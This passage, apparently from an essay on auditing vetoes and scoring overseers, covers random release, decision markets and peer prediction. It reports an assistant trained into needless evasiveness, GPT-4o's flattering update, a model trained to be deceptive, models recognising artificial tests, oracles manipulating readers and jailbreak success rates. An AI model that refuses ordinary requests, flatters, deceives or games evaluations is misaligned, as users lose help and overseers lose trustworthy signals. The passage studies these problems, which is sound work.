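*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), by Tax, de Vries and colleagues at the travel site Booking.com, reports that online businesses commonly approve a fixed share of transactions for this purpose, even though knowingly letting fraud through is expensive. Businesses that don't do this can underestimate how often they block legitimate transactions. In a simulation in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), the operator of a fraud filter believes that it wrongly flags 5 percent of legitimate cases,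 when the true rate is much higher.

Lenders seldom approve applications at random, or at least seldom let researchers see the results. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have rejected. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on 66 percent of these loans, compared with 39 percent of the loans Monedo approved in the usual way.

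That sample was expensive, but it allowed cheaper methods to be tested. When Kozodoi and colleagues judged a credit model on accepted customers alone, their estimate of how well it ranked applicants was off by 0.12, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When they also simulated the missing outcomes of rejected applicants from earlier risk estimates, the error fell to 0.01. Without the random sample, they could not have known which estimate to trust. A lender could presumably collect such a sample once, use it to choose a correction, and rely on that correction for a while.

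Exploring costs much less in some industries. An insurer learns whether a claim is fraudulent by investigating it, so it can explore by investigating a few randomly chosen claims along with the suspicious ones. This takes some extra staff time. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that an insurer who investigates only the claims its current model selects may never learn to recognise new types of fraud.

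### When staff overrule the lottery

*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007) describes an experiment that a South African lender ran because its senior managers thought their branch staff were too strict. Loan officers sorted the applicants they had rejected into hopeless and marginal cases. For some of the marginal cases, a computer then randomly instructed the officer to approve or reject the loan. The typical loan was $127 over four months, at an annual rate of 200 percent.

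Management had told the officers to follow the computer's decisions, but the officers approved only 53 percent of the loans it had marked for approval. Their pay gave them a reason to avoid risk. If they approved the applicants they liked best, the people who got loans were no longer a random sample. Karlan and Zinman therefore compared everyone the computer had marked for approval, including those the officers refused, with everyone it had marked for rejection. This understates the effect of a loan, but it keeps the officers' preferences out of the comparison.

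Six to twelve months later, people in the first group were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to have gone hungry. They also reported more depression and stress. The extra loans seem to have been profitable, though less so than the lender's ordinary loans. The managers were probably right about their staff, at least for marginal applicants. The experiment didn't test the hopeless cases, which never entered the lottery.

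Most audits of vetoes count how many were mistaken. This audit also measured how a refusal affected the person refused. That effect is part of *B*, the benefit lost through a false alarm.

### Starting lenient and tightening later

An overseer facing a new type of action has no record to audit and must decide how much to learn at the start. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, works out the best policy for a simple case in which all applicants look alike and the overseer sees an outcome only after accepting one. Under this policy, the overseer starts with a more lenient threshold than usual and tightens it as outcomes accumulate.

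Accepting an action early also provides information about later ones. Suppose a harmless action is worth 0.2 and a harmful one loses 0.8, so accepting is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 20 percent. The overseer puts the chance at 25 percent, on evidence worth about two past cases. Accepting one action then loses 0.05 on average. But there is a 75 percent chance that the action turns out harmless, which would lower the estimated risk to about 17 percent and make each later action worth 0.033. Over the next 100 actions, that possibility is worth about 0.75 × 100 × 0.033, or 2.5, which is 50 times the expected loss on the first. If the first action does harm, the overseer can stop accepting them. After 1,000 cases, one more outcome would hardly change the estimate, so the overseer no longer has a reason to accept an action with an expected loss.

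Wei also finds that the best policy needs no lottery if the overseer gives each later case slightly less weight than the one before. The policy accepts everyone until the record falls below the current threshold, then rejects everyone for good. A run of bad luck can therefore end the learning with the wrong answer, as in the hot stove effect, but the overseer has weighed that risk against the losses that more trials could bring. If the overseer gives full weight to the distant future, some chance of acceptance must always remain, however bad the record. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) extends the method to applicants of different kinds and reports better results than competing policies on synthetic and real data.

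Anthropic did the reverse with Fable 5's biology filter, which blocked nearly everything at launch and became narrower two months later. This is consistent with Wei's result, which assumes the overseer learns the outcome of whatever it accepts. A chatbot's operator rarely learns this, so leniency would have added risk and taught Anthropic little. Wei's model also adds up gains and losses as if they fell on one person, which is reasonable for a lender but not for a regulator whose early mistakes injure other people.

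### Decision markets

Random release also gives advisers a reason to be honest. Without it, an adviser whose warning leads to a veto never gets a score.

Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem through decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. In an ordinary prediction market, experts take turns revising a public forecast, and each earns the amount by which their revision improves the forecast's score. A decision market runs one such market for every option. The decision-maker picks the option with the best predicted outcome and cancels the other markets, because the outcomes of the rejected options will never be known.

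*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how this can go wrong for a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 67 percent chance of making a profit and wind 40 percent. The last expert to forecast knows that solar's true chance is only 33 percent and agrees with the market about wind. If the expert reports this, the company chooses wind and cancels the solar market, and the expert earns nothing for the correction. The expert earns more by correcting the solar forecast and falsely claiming that wind is hopeless, because the company then chooses solar and the expert is rewarded for the correction.

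Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give every option some chance of being chosen and divide each score by that chance. If an option has probability *d* and an expert's forecast for it would score *s*, the expert receives *s*/*d* when the option is chosen and nothing for that forecast otherwise. The expert's average score for the forecast is therefore *d* × *s*/*d* = *s*. The expert can no longer gain by steering the decision, so an honest forecast earns the best average score. Stripe uses the same weights to count fraud.

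Suppose an adviser recommending a veto earns $100 times one minus the Brier score. The adviser believes the action has an 8 percent chance of doing harm but considers saying 50 percent. If the outcome were always seen, this exaggeration would cost the adviser about $18 on average. If the blocked action has only a 5 percent chance of going ahead, and the payment isn't increased to compensate, the exaggeration costs 88 cents on average. Multiplying the payment by 20 brings the average penalty back to $18, but the office may then owe $2,000 for a single forecast. At a release rate of 1 in 1,000, the payment must be multiplied by 1,000, and the office may owe $100,000.

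Chen and colleagues prove that if some option has no chance of being chosen, no scoring rule can make honesty the uniquely best policy for every forecast. As the smallest chance approaches zero, the largest possible payment grows without limit. They also show how to stay within a budget. The smallest chance each option can have is the largest unweighted payment divided by the budget, and the best option gets all the remaining probability. An office with a $5,000 budget and a largest unweighted payment of $100 could set the smallest chance as low as 2 percent.

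The proof assumes that experts care only about their average payment and have no other interest in the decision. A real adviser might prefer a steady salary to a tiny chance of $100,000, and a modest fee cannot offset the incentive to lie for an adviser who holds the applicant's shares. The guarantee also covers only one forecast at a time. An expert who can forecast twice may mislead the others first and then earn money by correcting them.

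The biggest difficulty is that the decision-maker has to follow the result of the lottery. Chen and colleagues themselves doubt that a manager would hire the slower of two developers because of a random draw. The South African loan officers refused to follow the draw almost half the time, even though management had ordered them to. Once advisers expect the decision-maker to back out when the draw selects a frightening case, they can safely exaggerate the danger in such cases.

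### Advice without a lottery

A decision-maker who wants only a recommendation can avoid randomly letting blocked actions go ahead. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, considers a firm that asks an expert which option is best and always follows the answer. The paper shows that payment can then reward both the right recommendation and an honest estimate of how much value the firm should expect from it. Rewarding accuracy about anything else, such as the probability of one particular outcome, leads the expert to favour options that are easy to predict over better ones.

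Safety advisers who are graded on accuracy alone can get the best average score by recommending that every action be blocked. If an action has a 3 percent chance of doing harm, even an honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.029. If the office blocks the action and the risk disappears, a forecast of zero harm gets a perfect score of 0.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every sound payment scheme amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. The expert buys shares until the price exceeds what they expect a share to be worth, so their purchases reveal the value they expect. Owning shares also makes them want the project to do well. With several experts, nobody may bet against the project, since that would reward bad advice.

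Ordinary company shares would be the wrong payment for a safety adviser, because their price leaves out most of the harm to outsiders. The payment would have to depend on a measure that counts both the action's benefits and its damage to other people, and people would first have to agree on that measure. The scheme also doesn't show how the option the expert advised against would have turned out, so any false alarms stay hidden. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) instead proposes scoring experts on an observable proxy for the missing outcome.

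### Scoring an adviser on warnings nobody saw

Random release doesn't fully solve the problem of warnings that change the outcome. If staff know that an action went ahead despite a veto, they will probably watch it closely and step in early. The result then shows how much harm the action does under close supervision, which may be much less than the harm it would have done if nobody had been worried.

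Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a design that avoids this. Their term "oracle" means an AI system that only answers questions. They worried that a very capable one might choose its answers to manipulate readers. Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only on rare, randomly chosen occasions when nobody reads the answer. On those occasions an automatic system stores the forecast, waits for the outcome and scores it. The rest of the time people read the answer, but the oracle is shut down first and its reward is zero. It therefore does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody sees its forecast, and it gains nothing by influencing readers.

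They tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a forecast changed the result, so a company on course for a profit of 6 would make 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. Training the network only on occasions when its forecast was hidden reduced its error on such occasions to zero. Its public forecasts still didn't match the profits that followed, as intended, because they predicted what would happen if no forecast were published.

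That is the useful quantity for a warning system, because a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient wants to know the risk without treatment. A sepsis model trained this way would not lower its estimates because earlier alerts had worked. But the hospital would have to hide some alerts, including some correct ones. If the model raises 1,000 alerts a year, half of them correct, and treatment prevents 60 percent of the deteriorations correctly predicted, then hiding a random 2 percent of alerts leads to about six avoidable deteriorations a year. Few hospitals would or should accept that for a condition that can kill within hours.

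A hidden warning can be scored only if the action then goes ahead. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that to test a forecast of whether a treatment works, someone has to try the treatment when the forecast is hidden. An office that blocks by default whenever its adviser is silent will never score a forecast about a blocked action. They also say that nobody may put the same question to a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first would then be forecasting a world in which people had read the second's answer. An office can still use the method with a human reviewer as a backup, but the scores will describe the risk that remains when the reviewer works alone. That may be the more practical measure, because it shows how much the AI adviser adds.

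*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which warnings are hidden only inside the system's own model of the world. Nobody has to miss a real warning, but the forecast is never tested against a real outcome.

### Where a lottery is the wrong tool

Random release suits actions that are frequent and individually minor, with damage that shows quickly and that the operator can repair or pay for, as when a company refunds a stolen payment. No office should release an action at random if one bad result could be as serious as a death or a published password, which can't be undone. Random release also can't detect harms too rare to turn up in a small sample.

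Consent also matters, because the people who bear the risk are often not the ones who asked for the action. The South African lender didn't tell applicants about the lottery, but those it selected had requested the loan and could still turn it down. If a regulator wanted to test its vetoes on new chemical plants by lottery, the neighbours, who hadn't requested the plants, would have a strong claim to be asked first, and some would refuse.

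Attackers are a problem because they can retry blocked requests. If each try has a 5 percent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success is 40 percent after ten tries and 95 percent after 60. Manapat recommends making one random draw per payment session, so that every attempt in it gets the same result. This also keeps the statistics sound, since repeated attempts by one thief are not independent cases. A thief can still get another draw by starting a new session or buying another card.

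The danger is greater with a chatbot, because one success may be enough to cause serious harm. Instructions for a weapon can be copied forever once released, whereas the loss from a released payment is limited to the price of one television. An AI company could reasonably let through a random share of the requests in its safety margin, such as requests to look for software flaws that other tools already find, but it should not do this with requests for help making a virus more infectious.

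When an action cannot be released at random, overseers can often allow a smaller version. If an agent asks to refund 5,000 customers, the operator can let it refund 20 and check the results. This works when the damage grows in proportion to the size of the action, but not when it appears only at full scale, as with a trade large enough to move the market. Overseers can also start with supervised users. For example, a company could answer blocked virology questions for researchers at known laboratories who agree to be monitored and to report how they used the answers. Their experience would show how much useful work the veto prevents, but almost nothing about misuse, because people who accept monitoring are unlikely to be those the veto was meant to stop.

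Staged access combines the two. The overseer lets a small group use the product, states in advance what level of harm would end the trial, and admits a larger group if the first stage goes well. Drug trials follow this pattern. If *n* independent uses produce no harm, the overseer can be about 95 percent confident that the risk per use is below 3/*n*. An overseer with a 1 percent threshold therefore needs about 300 harmless uses before the trial alone can justify lifting the veto, and one with a 0.1 percent threshold needs about 3,000.

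Random selection can still help if more people want early access than the first stage can hold. Suppose 400 security firms apply to use a restricted model and the company draws 100 of them by lot. The 300 that wait are a fair comparison group, so the company can see whether early access led to more incidents and how many more flaws the first 100 fixed. These results apply only to firms like those that applied.

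Each stage has to last long enough for harm to appear. The US government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again only four days before it lifted the June controls for everyone. Access was formally staged, but officials could hardly have learned anything about the risk of a public release from four days without an incident.

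## Scoring overseers when the outcome never arrives

Some blocked actions are too dangerous to allow even in randomly chosen cases, so nobody will learn what they would have done. An organisation therefore can't reward good vetoes by checking forecasts against outcomes. It can instead compare the overseer with a rival, pay forecasters for predicting one another, or judge how the overseer reached the decision. Each of these methods also encourages some unwanted behaviour.

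### A contest between an overseer and an adviser

Babichenko models a contest between a decision-maker and an adviser, one of whom knows everything the other knows and something more. An observer tries to work out which one is better informed, but sees only the result of the decision-maker's choice. The observer uses what Babichenko calls a scoring test, which picks the winner from the average score over many rounds.

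If the decision-maker and the adviser choose at the same time, a scoring test can identify which is better informed. With two options, the decision-maker gains the value of the result if both chose the same option and loses that value if they chose differently. The decision-maker therefore tries to match the adviser, while the adviser tries to differ.

Suppose a veto is always worth 2, while letting the action go ahead is worth either 1 or 3 with equal probability. The adviser knows which, but the overseer does not. If the overseer decides by tossing a coin, the adviser can recommend the worse option every time. When going ahead is worth 3, the adviser recommends a veto, and the overseer gains 2 by vetoing half the time and loses 3 by going ahead the other half. When going ahead is worth 1, the adviser recommends it, and the overseer loses 2 by vetoing half the time and gains 1 by going ahead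 the other half. Both cases average −0.5. The overseer can limit the average loss to 0.4 by vetoing 60 percent of the time but can't eliminate it, so the adviser's extra knowledge eventually shows in the overseer's score.

The test found the right person, but by rewarding bad advice. It can also make the decisions worse. If everyone knows that one option is worth 9 and the other 1, the decision-maker's best strategy is to take the better option only one time in ten, because a mismatch on that option loses nine times as much. The public then gets an average of 1.8 per round instead of 9.

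Better scoring can't fully solve this problem. Babichenko proves that, with two options, no scoring test can both identify the better informed side and guarantee more than half of the attainable benefit, and a coin toss already guarantees half.

No scoring test works in general when one side responds to the other. But an overseer usually faces a simpler choice between a safe option (the veto) and a risky one, and a test exists for that case if the adviser commits first. A veto scores zero. If the overseer allows the action, an adviser who recommended it loses points for any harm, and an adviser who opposed it loses points for any benefit. An adviser who is better informed than the overseer can avoid losing points on average by giving good advice. If the overseer is better informed, the overseer can allow actions exactly when the advice is wrong, so the adviser keeps losing points.

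An overseer could therefore win by allowing an action it knows to be harmful, just to embarrass the adviser who recommended it. It would also veto harmless actions that the adviser was right to support, so drug regulators should not be scored this way.

Even this test fails if the overseer decides first, because an ignorant adviser can object to vetoes in the same pattern as a knowledgeable one and leave the same public record. More complicated tests help only when the choices are simultaneous. The observer can then run the contest in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and reward good results in all the others. Over 10,000 decisions, only the 100 contest rounds would have the bad incentives.

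### Sealed forecasts

These problems arise because the observer sees only choices. Babichenko shows that they largely disappear if both sides also forecast the result of the action taken. The observer compares their squared errors, and the better-informed side wins. An adviser who doesn't yet know the decision can give a forecast for each option, and the observer scores only the forecast for the option chosen.

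An office could do this with the two probabilities in the veto record. The overseer and an outside adviser would each fill in both numbers without seeing the other's answers, and a third person would open the two records together. This would keep the adviser from tailoring an objection to a decision already made and the overseer from copying a well-informed adviser.

Sealed forecasts work only if some actions go ahead, because an overseer who blocks everything can never be shown to have forecast worse. Babichenko also proposes that the two sides take turns deciding, so the public can compare their results. Two review teams in the same agency could do that, but a government won't let a critic take turns using its powers.

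The model differs from real oversight in that its two sides care only about winning, agree on what counts as a good result and see that result at once. In practice, harm may take years to appear. A company may also know its product better than the regulator does, while the regulator knows more about how similar products have failed. The theorems are better read as a warning about judging people by their choices alone than as a prediction that officials will sabotage their own decisions.

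### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Another approach replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into two separate teams and pay each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. If the other team is likely to research the question carefully and answer honestly, a forecaster's best guess about its median is their own best guess about the truth.

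In the first experiment, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities, such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases, a few weeks ahead. One group competed for accuracy prizes, another competed for prizes for matching a panel of 17 superforecasters, and a third entered a random prize draw. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast, the accuracy prizes worked slightly better.

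This shows that people can forecast well when their pay doesn't depend on the outcome. But Lehmann points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) that the participants had to match a panel they knew to be good. Two teams of equals might have less reason to treat each other's answers as a guide to the truth.

The second study asked questions whose answers could never be checked. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many American COVID-19 deaths each of 13 policies would prevent. The teams didn't communicate, yet they ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. The forecasters expected a policy combining masks with a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths, more than 40,000 in 2020.

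The two teams also forecast total deaths, which later became known. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but just under 379,000 people died. They expected about 110,000 deaths in all of 2021, but there were almost 317,000 by the end of September. Reciprocal scoring would not penalise two teams for making the same mistake. Their agreement on the policies is therefore evidence that the method gives stable answers, but much weaker evidence that the answers are right.

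The method also discourages people from using evidence that the other team may not have. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, which are less likely to miss evidence. If each of 50 members has an independent 10 percent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that the whole team misses it is about 0.5 percent. A large team won't help if the evidence is secret, as officials may have claimed about Fable 5, because everyone without clearance will miss it.

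### Why agreement can pay better than honesty

Reciprocal scoring is a type of peer prediction, a family of methods that compare people's reports when nobody can check them. The simplest version pays two people when their answers match, but this can discourage honest minority opinions. Suppose one in five blocked actions is dangerous, and each of two reviewers judges three cases in four correctly. If one reviewer thinks an action is dangerous, there is only a 46 percent chance that the other agrees, so she is more likely to match by saying "harmless".

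Standard peer prediction removes that incentive by converting her answer into a forecast of the other reviewer's answer. The office treats "dangerous" as a forecast that the other reviewer has a 46 percent chance of saying "dangerous", or 29 percent if she says "harmless", and scores the forecast with the Brier rule. If the other reviewer answers honestly, she gets her best average score by doing the same.

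But the two can get a better score by agreeing to call everything harmless, which they can do without reading any files. Their average Brier score is then 0.08, compared with 0.22 for an honest pair (lower is better).

Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers repeatedly played a simple peer prediction game, which paid them according to each other's answers. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, and people on a fixed fee told the truth more often. The experiment favoured the fixed fee because cheating was unusually easy and honesty took no effort. In a later experiment by Baillon and colleagues, participants could do extra unpaid work to gather evidence before answering. Those paid according to other people's answers did more of this work than those on a fixed fee, but less than those paid according to the true outcome. Peer-based pay therefore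 seems most useful when an honest answer takes work and the forecasters can't easily coordinate.

Some newer methods pay people most when everyone answers honestly, but many require each person to answer several questions, and they are hard to explain. After reviewing more than 25 methods, Lehmann concluded that the evidence was still too weak to recommend using them in science, policy or business. Simply telling people that honest answers pay best has worked in several experiments, but professional reviewers would have time to find out that this isn't always true.

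### A market that settles itself

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) uses the last forecast in a sequence as a substitute for the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the organiser pays most forecasters by how much they moved the estimate towards the final one, and pays the last few a flat fee. An office that wants about 20 scored forecasters and 5 on a flat fee would set the chance of closing at 4 percent.

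For example, a forecaster who lowers the estimate of harm from 10 to 5 percent earns money if the final estimate is below about 7 percent, and loses money if it is higher. The last forecaster has seen everyone else's contribution and so should know the most. Repeating the previous number earns nothing, so forecasters can't collude in the easy way the two reviewers could.

The proof that honesty is a stable strategy needs strong assumptions. Forecasters must start from the same beliefs, reason perfectly and each hold evidence that is independent of the others' evidence, given the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues say the most important next step is to test the market on people.

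*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) raises two further worries that apply to vetoes. The theory assumes that forecasts don't affect the outcome and that forecasters don't care what it is. The first assumption fails when a forecast leads to a veto, though the office can partly avoid this by asking about harm if the action goes ahead, as it does in the veto record. It is harder to find knowledgeable forecasters who have no stake in whether a new model or drug is released.

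Independent evidence may be the hardest condition to meet. If every forecaster has read the same faulty safety test, the last forecaster will trust it too. The market will then reward those who trusted the test and penalize anyone who noticed the fault.

Knowledgeable groups can err in the same direction, as they did in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI did reach that level by then. Both groups also underestimated progress on three other AI tests. If the organisers had paid each group only for predicting the other group's forecasts, someone who correctly expected rapid progress would have lost money by forecasting it.

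The tournament also showed no consistent link between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks. So when an optimist and a pessimist disagree about a danger nobody can test, their records on short-term questions may not show whom to trust.

An agency can reduce the problem of shared errors by checking a few cases thoroughly. Lehmann notes that under an ordinary scoring rule, honest forecasting is still the best strategy if there is only some chance that anyone will check the answer. An agency could pick a tenth of its vetoes at random, have specialists spend a week investigating each one by replaying the action in a sealed copy or running new laboratory tests, and score forecasters on those cases. Forecasters would then be predicting what a thorough investigation finds, which can differ from the truth but is a better target than their colleagues' opinions.

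### Judging the procedure or the result

Most organisations ask overseers to explain their decisions rather than paying them by formula. Psychologists distinguish accountability for process, in which people must justify how they decided, from accountability for outcomes, in which only results count. A boss who judges vetoes by outcomes will mostly hear about the harmful actions an overseer failed to veto.

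In a 1999 review of experiments on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that it improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People were most self-critical when they knew, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain it to a well-informed audience whose views they didn't know. It also helped if the audience cared about accuracy and about how people had reached their conclusions. People who knew what the audience thought tended to agree with it, and those who had already committed to an opinion looked for reasons why they had been right.

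An overseer who reports to a minister known for caution will find reasons to block, and an evaluator who reports to the head of product will find reasons to approve. Asking for the forecast before anyone senior has commented would help in both cases. An inquiry held after a public decision is likely to produce a defence of it.

The same problem appears outside laboratory studies of students. *Do the Right Thing* studied staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes made them favour information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

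Many of the early experiments favoured judging people by process. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews those benefits but finds blind spots in the research. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) tested people on tasks that required combining several clues. Having to justify their process helped when each clue simply added to or subtracted from the answer. It didn't help when the meaning of one clue depended on another, as it often does in a safety decision. For example, a chemical may be harmless alone but dangerous next to a heat source.

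Forecasters may do better when they are judged by results. In a ten-month forecasting tournament, people accountable for accuracy did better than people accountable for sound reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Those accountable for their reasoning were better at sharing useful knowledge. People accountable for both did better than those accountable for reasoning alone. This suggests scoring an overseer's forecasts for the actions it allows and reviewing its reasoning for the actions it blocks, which have no result to score.

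### Doctors and managers who protect themselves

A defensive decision protects the person making it at the expense of the people it is supposed to serve. In a 2005 survey by David Studdert and colleagues, 93 percent of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits said they practised defensive medicine. Many ordered unnecessary scans. Some avoided risky procedures or patients with complicated problems, which is close to a veto.

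Doctors who want cheaper insurance have a reason to exaggerate in such a survey, and their answers don't show how much their care changed. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found a better comparison in the American military, where active-duty patients treated in military hospitals could not sue for negligence but their family members could. In a 2019 paper, they estimated that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. They called the evidence suggestive. If they are right, defensive medicine is real but much less important than the 93 percent figure implies.

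Managers report similar behaviour. For a 2019 study, Florian Artinger, Sabrina Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer surveyed 950 managers in a public administration. On average, the managers said that about a quarter of their most important recent decisions had been defensive, meaning they had chosen an option worse for the organisation but safer for themselves. The figure is self-reported, and nobody checked whether the rejected options would have turned out better.

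Defensive people protect themselves against whichever mistake would get them into trouble, so fear of blame can cause misses as well as false alarms. A doctor may order a scan and a regulator may ask for another trial, but an evaluator whose employer wants to launch a product may approve it.

### What training teaches an AI overseer

Training can give an AI overseer the same one-sided incentives that a human overseer has from protecting a career. The AI can get a perfect score by blocking everything if developers penalise only misses, or by allowing everything if they penalise only refusals of harmless requests.

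In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the people who rated an early assistant's answers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. After one objectionable question, the assistant could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. OpenAI had the reverse problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Training a safety filter on user ratings would reward it for giving people what they want in much the same way, though GPT-4o itself was not acting as an overseer.

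Penalising both errors isn't enough if developers hear about one more often than the other. As before, let *L* be the loss from a miss and *B* the benefit lost through a false alarm. If developers learn of a share *m* of misses and a share *f* of false alarms, and train on the errors they know about, the system learns to block when the probability of harm is above

*fB*/(*fB* + *mL*)

The table assumes that a miss is really 20 times as bad as a false alarm, which makes the right threshold 4.8 percent.

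| Misses that developers learn of | False alarms that developers learn of | Threshold the system learns |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 4.8 percent |
| All | One in ten | 0.5 percent |
| One in ten | All | 33 percent |
| All | None | 0, so it blocks everything |
| None | All | 100 percent, so it allows everything |

The second row could describe a filter whose users rarely complain but whose failures make the news. The third could describe a filter that helps fraudsters, because their victims seldom learn which model was involved, while annoyed customers complain at once. Nobody chose the threshold in either case. Developers can correct the threshold by giving more weight to the error they hear about less, but first they have to estimate how many of those errors they are missing, for example by reviewing a random sample of blocked requests.

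Measuring both missed attacks and unnecessary refusals seems to help. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested an early set of safety classifiers that resisted attackers well but refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In 2025 they reported that a revised version cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, while refusals on a sample of real traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points. The jailbreak figure alone might not have distinguished the revised version from the early one. Both figures depend on a judgement about which requests are harmful.

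Peer prediction could supply a training signal where no such judgement is reliable. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) have several language models answer the same question. A small separate model predicts one model's answer, first without help and then after seeing another model's answer. The more that other answer improves the prediction, the higher it scores.

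They used these scores to train an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive. This restored most of the lost truthfulness, even when the model making the predictions had only 0.135 billion parameters. A language model that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. An organisation with a weak but trusted model might therefore use it to train a much stronger overseer.

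The researchers could measure this success because their questions had known answers, which veto forecasts usually lack. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty remains a nearly stable strategy among models with different starting beliefs if the pool is large and drawn from a representative population. But a belief shared by the whole population can still be false. Two classifiers trained on similar data might both treat any question about viruses as dangerous. Each would then help predict the other's answers, so peer scoring would reward both for blocking a student's homework question.

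Developers can add thorough checks on a few cases, as with human forecasters. Rare checks are easier to use with an AI system in one respect, because a training reward is only a number and can be multiplied by 1,000 at no financial cost. But very rare, very large rewards make training erratic. Since models can recognise artificial tests, developers should draw the cases at random from real traffic after the overseer has committed to its forecasts.

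## Vetoes against rare and irreversible harm

Nobody has yet caused a pandemic with the help of an AI model, so an overseer who restricts a model because it might help cause one has no past cases to check that forecast against. Testing the forecast by releasing a random share of the blocked requests would be reckless, and forecasters who score one another may all share the same mistaken belief. The overseer can still work out whether a delay would bring useful information, and can test the parts of the forecast that can be checked sooner.

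### What a clean record can prove

Statisticians have a name, the rule of three, for the 3/*n* limit that staged access relies on. If an action does harm with probability *p* each time, independently of the other times, the chance of *n* harmless trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small risks that chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

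To be 95 percent confident that a risk is below 1 in 10,000, an overseer needs about 30,000 harmless trials. If one trial does harm, the overseer needs about 47,000 trials in total.

Developers will never release 30,000 frontier models. Twenty releases without a catastrophe are compatible with a risk anywhere from zero to 14 percent per release. The 14 percent is an upper bound, not an estimate, so this record justifies neither alarm nor optimism.

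Counting conversations instead of releases gives a larger sample but doesn't help much. If one user in a million is a would-be attacker, a random 30,000 users will probably include none. The trials also have to resemble the cases the overseer cares about, and trials of older models may not, because a new model matters mainly for the things it can do that they couldn't.

### When waiting is worth the cost

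In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed whether to develop a natural area when people may later learn that it was more valuable untouched. They showed that a positive expected benefit is not enough to justify development, because it can't be undone, whereas people who wait can still develop the area later. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

Suppose an action gains 10 if harmless and loses 100 if harmful, and the chance of harm is 5 percent. The threshold for a veto is about 9 percent, so allowing the action is better than blocking it permanently. But if waiting a year would lose a tenth of the benefit and reveal whether the action is harmful, delaying is better than either.

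| Choice | If harmless (95%) | If harmful (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 10 | −100 | 4.5 |
| Wait a year, learn the answer, then decide | 9 | 0 | 8.55 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then go ahead | 9 | −100 | 3.55 |

Waiting nearly doubles the expected value if the answer arrives, and otherwise wastes a year. Even an imperfect test can justify the delay. In this example, a test that never raises a false alarm has to catch only 19 percent of dangerous actions.

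The case for waiting also depends on irreversibility. If the operator could notice the harm and stop it after losing only 5, going ahead would be worth 9.25, which beats waiting even for a perfect answer.

A delay has no informational value if nobody is running tests, if no likely result would change the decision, or if the information comes only from taking the action. The last problem is common with vetoes. For example, a regulator can't learn a drug's rare side effects if nobody takes it. A veto can also do irreversible harm, as when patients die waiting for a drug, and in such cases both allowing and vetoing the action close off options.

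Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich showed in 2000 that expecting better information later can justify taking more risk now, because people also expect to manage the consequences better. Whether it justifies more risk or less depends on their attitude to risk.

The stage of AI development at which a veto applies affects how many options it preserves. A company can withdraw a model from public use, but METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that a trained model can still be stolen while it sits unused. A veto on training prevents this risk, which remains if the veto applies only to release.

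### Losses large enough to justify any veto

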